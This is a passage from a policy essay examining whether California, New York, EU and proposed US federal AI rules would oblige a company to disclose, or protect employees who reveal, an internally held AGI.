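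The American rules are even weaker if AGI is months away, because neither state requires companies to disclose a forecast. A company could expect AGI by March, plan its spending around that date and comply with both laws without telling anyone.

### What the public would learn

California requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. New York will require much the same. A voter can learn from these documents how a company intends to behave and how dangerous it thinks its products are.

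But a model counts as released only when the company makes it available to someone outside, and access given mainly for development or testing doesn't count. As long as a company kept its AGI to itself, it would owe the public no report on it. None of these rules requires the running list of internal test results that Kokotajlo proposed.

California nearly required companies to publish more. According to an analysis from the California Legislature, late amendments removed risk assessments of internal models from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue.

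The freedom-of-information laws in California and New York won't help the public much, because both states exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risk. California must produce a yearly report on incidents from 2027, and New York from 2028, but these reports will combine the details and remove the companies' names. Citizens might learn that three serious incidents had occurred, but not which companies were responsible.

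Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that had AGI could stay silent about it without breaking either rule. If its chief executive said "our systems are nowhere near AGI", that would be a lie about capability, and a prosecutor would have to argue that it also misled people about catastrophic risk.

In Europe, companies that follow the code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but only as far as needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information. The public might not see the forecasts that the AI Office receives.

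### Trade secrets and redactions

Companies object that disclosure helps competitors and thieves. When Google agreed to sign the European code in July 2025, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage companies from developing and releasing models in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act.

The objection is strongest against what the AI Office can receive. Samwald and colleagues list examples of what a model report might need to contain, including new designs that greatly improve efficiency and newly discovered ways of making models more capable. These are data hazards, and a rival would pay a great deal for them. The law requires the office to keep such information confidential, but a spy who got into its files could learn the methods of several companies at once. California's legislators also gave security as their reason for secrecy,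 finding that the confidential reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

This is a good reason to keep the details from the public and to limit how many a regulator holds. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the conclusion that a company has AGI, or a rough date for it. Company executives already forecast such dates in public.

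Critics fear that redactions will leave the public with very little information. California and New York let companies decide which redactions are necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Companies must describe and justify each redaction, but they can keep part of the explanation secret for the same reasons. They must keep the full text for five years, but regulators don't automatically get a copy in either state. An earlier text from the New York State Senate would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol on request, but the final version does not include that clause.

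The critics have a strong case, given how Anthropic treated METR's evidence in October. An outside auditor who could see the full documents would have answered much of their objection without exposing anything to rivals. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow, but the final law doesn't require them. New York's legislators also dropped audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

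However, a company with a secret AGI would hardly need to redact anything, because the documents it must publish describe its procedures and the models it has released. Stricter limits on redaction would make these documents more informative, but they would still not have to mention the AGI. New York could close this gap more easily than California, because its office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements by regulation.

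### Which employees the law protects

If a company doesn't have to announce its AGI, the public may depend on an employee to reveal it. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and building AGI in secret is not illegal.

SB 53 gives some AI employees broader protection. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, as long as the danger comes from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to the company punishing her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports and give anyone who makes one monthly updates on the investigation.

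This burden of proof matters because outsiders can rarely tell why a company dismissed someone. Sayidali and her co-authors describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation.

But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trained the AGI and was alarmed by it might not qualify. Other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but a company that kept quiet about its AGI might not have violated anything. The late amendments also removed protection for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,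 2025) reports that critics complained that such changes left too few people protected.

SB 53 protects an employee only if she reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect her if she tells a newspaper. The 2024 letter called for much broader protection, which would have let staff go to the public once other channels had failed.

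The RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection, but Sayidali and colleagues note that New York, unlike most states, already protects some reports of dangers that break no law. The European code's examples of a healthy culture include not retaliating against people who report serious risks to the authorities, which is a softer requirement than a ban on retaliation. A separate EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and sometimes those who go public, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report.

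### Bills in Congress

No federal law would require the company to tell the government about its AGI, or clearly protect an employee who did. The NSA already examines unreleased models, so officials might well find out anyway. But that arrangement is private, and the administration could change it without telling anyone.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, even if the harm they feared would not count as a catastrophe under California's law. Sayidali and her co-authors illustrate the difference with the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the danger beforehand and warned the government. Under Grassley's bill, she would only need to reasonably believe that the danger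 was substantial and specific. She would still need to point to a danger, so simply reporting "we have AGI" might not be enough.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, which gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the House and a Senate committee had each passed a version by mid-October. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reports that senators were still arguing over other parts of the bill in November. It was still pending at the start of December.

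Congress could also weaken the existing rules by passing a federal law that overrides state laws, which is called pre-emption. President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation shortly before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes a narrower bill, which House members introduced in July, that would require audits and transparency reports.

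Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a stronger draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz, and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill that month, largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears that AI was out of control. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that other senators proposed in October to make large AI contractors report to the Defense Department.

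If the government had the power to block models, it could learn more than it does under the state laws, because officials would need to know about a model before its release. They might still not learn about models that a company never meant to release. Pre-empting the state laws without replacing them would remove even California's quarterly summaries. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December 2026, and any bill it has not passed when its term ends on January 3 will lapse.
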